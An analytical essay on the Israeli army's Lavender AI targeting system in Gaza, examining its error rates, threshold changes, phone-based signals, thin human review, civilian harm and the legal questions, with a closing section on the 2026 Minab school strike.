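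A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, gives examples of what might raise someone's score in such a system, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, moving house frequently and changing phones every few months. Militants presumably move and change phones partly to avoid surveillance, so a detector that treats this behaviour as suspicious makes evasion riskier. But it also raises the scores of civilians who do the same because of the war.

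Suppose that in peacetime 30% of militants and 3% of other people have recently changed phones. A recent change then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by ten. If one person in 61 is a militant, the odds rise from 1 to 60 to 10 to 60, a probability of 14%. Now suppose that fighting, theft and damage raise the shares to 60% and 40%. A new phone should now multiply the odds by only 1.5, which gives a probability of 2.4%. A model that still uses the peacetime figures will assign a 14% probability to everyone with a new phone, including two-fifths of the innocent population.

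Retraining on wartime data could correct the error. Sariel's book doesn't mention Lavender, and the army hasn't published Lavender's inputs, so outsiders can't tell whether the system used phone changes or how it weighted them.

### A threshold that followed the demand for targets

According to Abraham, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A senior officer whom he calls B. said that this was the peak and that the number "changed all the time", because it depended on where officers set the threshold. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

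B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at officers to find more. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an essay strongly critical of the war, describes similar pressure at the top, citing an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told that the army didn't have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

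If these accounts are right, the operator lowered its threshold without any prompting from the adversary. This matters in deciding who caused the extra harm, because to an outsider the change would look the same as a response to militants who had learned to hide.

A lower threshold also makes the average error rate misleading. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 5% of them wrongly, and a looser one marks 37,000, 10% of them wrongly. The number of people wrongly marked rises from 1,000 to 3,700. Of the 17,000 people added, 2,700 are innocent, or about 16%, compared with 10% of the whole list. An officer who treats every mark as equally reliable will overestimate the evidence against the people added by the looser threshold.

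### What the 10% error rate leaves out

The best-known figure about Lavender is that about 10% of the people it marked were not members of Hamas's armed wing. Abraham's sources said the figure came from a manual check of a random sample of several hundred targets. Lavender was 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas in that check. About two weeks into the war, the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists.

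In fraud detection, this would be called a precision of 90%. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. The false positive rate would be far lower, at roughly one innocent man or boy in 300, if everyone on the list was male, as about half of Gaza's people are. That rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but each of Lavender's errors could lead to a family's death.

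The sample of 300 targets is large enough for a rough figure, though chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points either way. A more important uncertainty is what counted as correct. One source who had worked with Lavender's data team said that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition of a militant, they would have counted some civilians as correctly marked.

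The check also seems to have asked only whether the marked person belonged to Hamas. For a strike to hit him, two further things had to be true:

chance of a correct strike = chance he is a militant × chance the phone is still his × chance he is there when the bomb lands

If the last two are each 95%, the result is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81%. The 95% figures are only illustrative, but the sources described both failures. Abraham reports that some strikes hit homes while the target was out, because officers had not checked in real time.

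Even a perfect version of Lavender would have left most of the danger to bystanders in place. One officer, A., described a typical calculation of one Hamas member and ten civilians in a house. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and ten of the marked men were innocent:

| | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Militants | 90 |
| Men marked by mistake | 10 |
| Other people in the ten wrongly chosen houses | 100 |
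| Other people in the 90 correctly chosen houses | 900 |

Removing all of Lavender's mistakes would save 110 people, but 900 bystanders would still die because the army chose to bomb junior militants at home. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. B. said the limit later fell to five, which made it difficult to attack when a whole family was home, and then rose again. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to conserve the more expensive ones.

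### Were the phone handovers evasion?

B. said Lavender's most common mistake occurred when a Hamas target had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". The army would then bomb that person in his house with his family, which B. said "happened often".

The human check could hardly catch this mistake. Several sources said that for junior targets, the only required check was that the person was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B., who said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", spent about 20 seconds on each target, usually enough to hear whether the voice on the phone was a man's.

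The check may also explain why everyone on B.'s list of recipients is male. If a militant gave his phone to his wife, an officer who heard her voice would normally reject the target, whereas his brother's voice would pass the check. Militants may therefore have given phones to women just as often, without this leading to the strikes that B. remembered.

Neither B. nor the other officers say why the militants gave their phones away. A militant who knows that Israel tracks phones has reason to get rid of his, and might even hope that someone else will draw the attack. But another of Abraham's sources gave more ordinary reasons. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," he said, describing people who lose a phone or give it to a friend or a wife. Human Rights Watch notes that people in conflict zones may switch devices or numbers in an emergency, when network access can change suddenly.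 A family with one working battery might share one phone between several adults.

The army's records could show why phones changed hands. If militants were passing on phones to avoid strikes, their phones should have changed hands more often than those of neighbours with similar jobs and families, and the gap should have widened after the militants learned how the strikes worked. If the cause was displacement and damage, handovers should have risen about equally for everyone on a street soon after bombing or an evacuation order. The army has the data to make this comparison but has not published one. Until someone does, B.'s account is evidence that handovers put bystanders at risk, but not that militants adapted to Lavender.

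A longer check of who was using a phone would protect the brother whether or not militants were deliberately passing their phones to civilians. But if they were, they could coach the new owner or choose a brother with a similar voice, so the check would have to keep changing.

### Phones as a count of civilians

Phone data could also lead the army to undercount civilians. Human Rights Watch examined another tool the Israeli military used to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. The tool divided the territory into 620 blocks and used the locations of more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left each one. Officers told journalists that this information influenced what the military could do in an area and which weapons it would use.

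This system lowers its estimate of how many people are present when fewer phones are active. But Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, its only power station had stopped for lack of fuel, and bombing had damaged the phone network. Suppose a block normally has 1,000 residents and 450 active phones, a ratio close to Gaza's average before the war. If all the residents stay but only 90 phones still have power and a signal, a simple count would give an estimate of 200 people. A commander might then approve an attack they would have ruled out if they had known the true number.

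Human Rights Watch couldn't establish whether or how the military corrected for dead phones. It found data on the military's evacuation website that seemed to come from such a system, including population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. The count was most likely to miss the people least able to charge a phone or leave. These bystanders did nothing to confuse the software, and no militant had to adapt for this to happen.

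### The army's denial and the limits of the testimony

The Israeli military rejects the main claims about Lavender. It told Abraham that its tools only assist officers, that an analyst must independently verify each target, and that it assesses each strike individually for its military advantage and expected harm to civilians. It denied having a kill list of the kind he described. In another statement, included in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". According to Human Rights Watch, it has acknowledged only a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources".

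The broadest part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a public lecture that the head of data science and AI at the Israeli army's Unit 8200 gave in February 2023. The lecture was about a machine-learning tool for finding "new terrorists", which he said the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. He described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and choosing a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions, but the lecture came before 7 October, so it can't show how carefully they made them afterwards.

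The dispute over human review therefore rests mostly on testimony. The six officers had first-hand experience and described some of their own actions in unflattering terms, which makes invention less likely. But they were anonymous, each saw only part of the system, and their accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. Yet other sources said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said officers added tens of thousands of people to the home-tracking software a few weeks after its first use. If E. is right, Lavender had much less time to do harm than one might infer from the figure of 37,000. Abraham also doesn't report how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

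*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. But it finds that the number of targets struck supports the argument that people weren't thoroughly analysing each one, and that the army seems to have used AI to speed up and expand targeting rather than refine it.

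Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or 37 days for a hundred analysts working ten hours a day. A much more careful review was therefore feasible over several weeks, but not at the speed that B. said his superiors demanded. One intelligence source defended the quick checks, saying the army couldn't spare an officer's time to investigate every junior militant during a war. B. himself defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His concern about biased human judgement is fair, but it is a reason to check both the software's decisions and the soldiers'.

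RUSI also discusses what happens after a strike. Abraham's sources reportedly said that the army had stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If so, it would rarely have learned that it had hit the wrong man or that the target was not there. Like a bank that never finds out which refused payments were honest, it would have had few new labels to correct the detector, and the original 10% figure would have become steadily less informative.

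### New accounts in 2026

Abraham and Szor (2026) introduce a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, in *‘NAZA’*, titled after a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor report that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the bombed house, but they don't give an error rate. This supports the earlier reports of strikes on absent men, but it isn't fully independent of them, because Abraham had already published some of the same testimony.

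Abraham and Szor go further and conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. If they are right, many of these deaths weren't errors, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented them. Zlochin (2026) disputes this in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, arguing that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties and that the film's witnesses may not have had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. An interview in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* likewise presents AI as a way to assess and reduce collateral damage.

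Software that estimates civilian deaths could reduce the danger to civilians if officers cancel a strike or choose a smaller bomb when the estimate is high. It could also help them approve strikes more quickly when the estimate is within a fixed limit. RUSI sees no reason to doubt the army's estimates, given the quality of Israeli intelligence, but Abraham's sources said the software miscounted the civilians in each house.

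Ben Daniel argues that the pace of attacks matters more than the accuracy of any one of them. By 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. By those figures, the daily rate was at least 2.9 times that of 2014. If a new tool halves the civilian deaths per strike but the army carries out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 50%.

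This is a sound warning, but the totals can't show how much of the increase AI caused. The 15,000 targets included buildings as well as people, and Israel's aims in 2023 were very different from those in 2014. Ben Daniel cites two broader measures of the war's harm, a United Nations satellite analysis that found damage to about 78% of Gaza's buildings by July 2025 and a Health Ministry count of more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Neither figure shows how much of that harm came from strikes that began with a phone or a Lavender score.

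*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict.

### Civilians used as cover and the attacker's duties

That law doesn't set a maximum error rate for a detector. As Human Rights Watch explains, the principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and allows them to deliberately attack only military targets. The law presumes that a person is a civilian, and attackers must take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. The separate rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

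A score can be one piece of evidence in this process, but a high average precision doesn't establish the status of a particular man, especially one just above the threshold. Human Rights Watch concludes that officers would be violating the laws of war if they acted on Lavender's results without enough scrutiny, as Abraham's sources describe, and killed civilians as a result. It doesn't identify which strikes violated those laws, because it couldn't document when and where the army used these tools.

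The Israeli military says that Hamas places fighters and equipment among civilians and uses civilians as human shields. The six officers partly agreed, saying that Hamas deliberately builds tunnels under hospitals and schools and that its fighters travel in ambulances. Hamas almost certainly takes cover this way in response to Israeli surveillance and air power, though the practice doesn't depend on Lavender. One source said that senior commanders often hid in tunnels beneath civilian buildings, so an airstrike on them was bound to kill civilians.

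Using civilians as shields is unlawful, but it doesn't make them lawful targets. RUSI stresses that they remain civilians and that an army must obey the law whatever its enemy does. The attacker still has to verify the target, choose a time and weapon that limit harm to civilians, and call off the strike if that harm would be excessive.

The rule does reward the side that breaks the law to some extent, since a commander who surrounds himself with families becomes harder to attack. But it doesn't give him immunity, because a strike may still be lawful if the military advantage is great enough. The alternative would remove protection from people who had no say in where he hid, and would let an attacker give less weight to civilian deaths whenever the enemy broke the law. That would have the same effect on bystanders as an operator ignoring the harm that false alarms do to them.

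The use of civilians as cover explains much less about the strikes on junior militants. Several officers said the army chose to bomb these men in homes where no military activity was taking place, because they were easier to find there. A militant who sleeps at home with his children isn't necessarily using them as shields. The law allows an attack on a fighter at home, but the attack must still meet every other legal requirement.

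A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians per junior militant is hard to reconcile with proportionality, because it doesn't compare the expected deaths with the value of a particular target. It was also high by recent American standards. Abraham quotes Peter Gersten, a general in the campaign against Islamic State, saying that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. RUSI notes that these American limits are controversial too, since any such number assigns a value to some people's lives.

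### The school in Minab

In 2026, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that, citing American officials, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

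Nothing in these reports suggests that Iranian forces had changed their behaviour to mislead the targeting system, or that the Americans had relaxed a rule in response. An outdated record can lead to a strike on a school even when no adversary has tried to mislead the system, just as an old link between a name and a phone can lead to a strike on a younger brother.

The remedy is different, though. Recent images and a check of what a building is now used for should catch most mistakes of this kind, and a school's staff won't change its appearance to defeat the check. But Taliban leaders who knew how the Americans tracked them could mix up their SIM cards again at the next meeting, so a corrected list of phones might be wrong again within a day.
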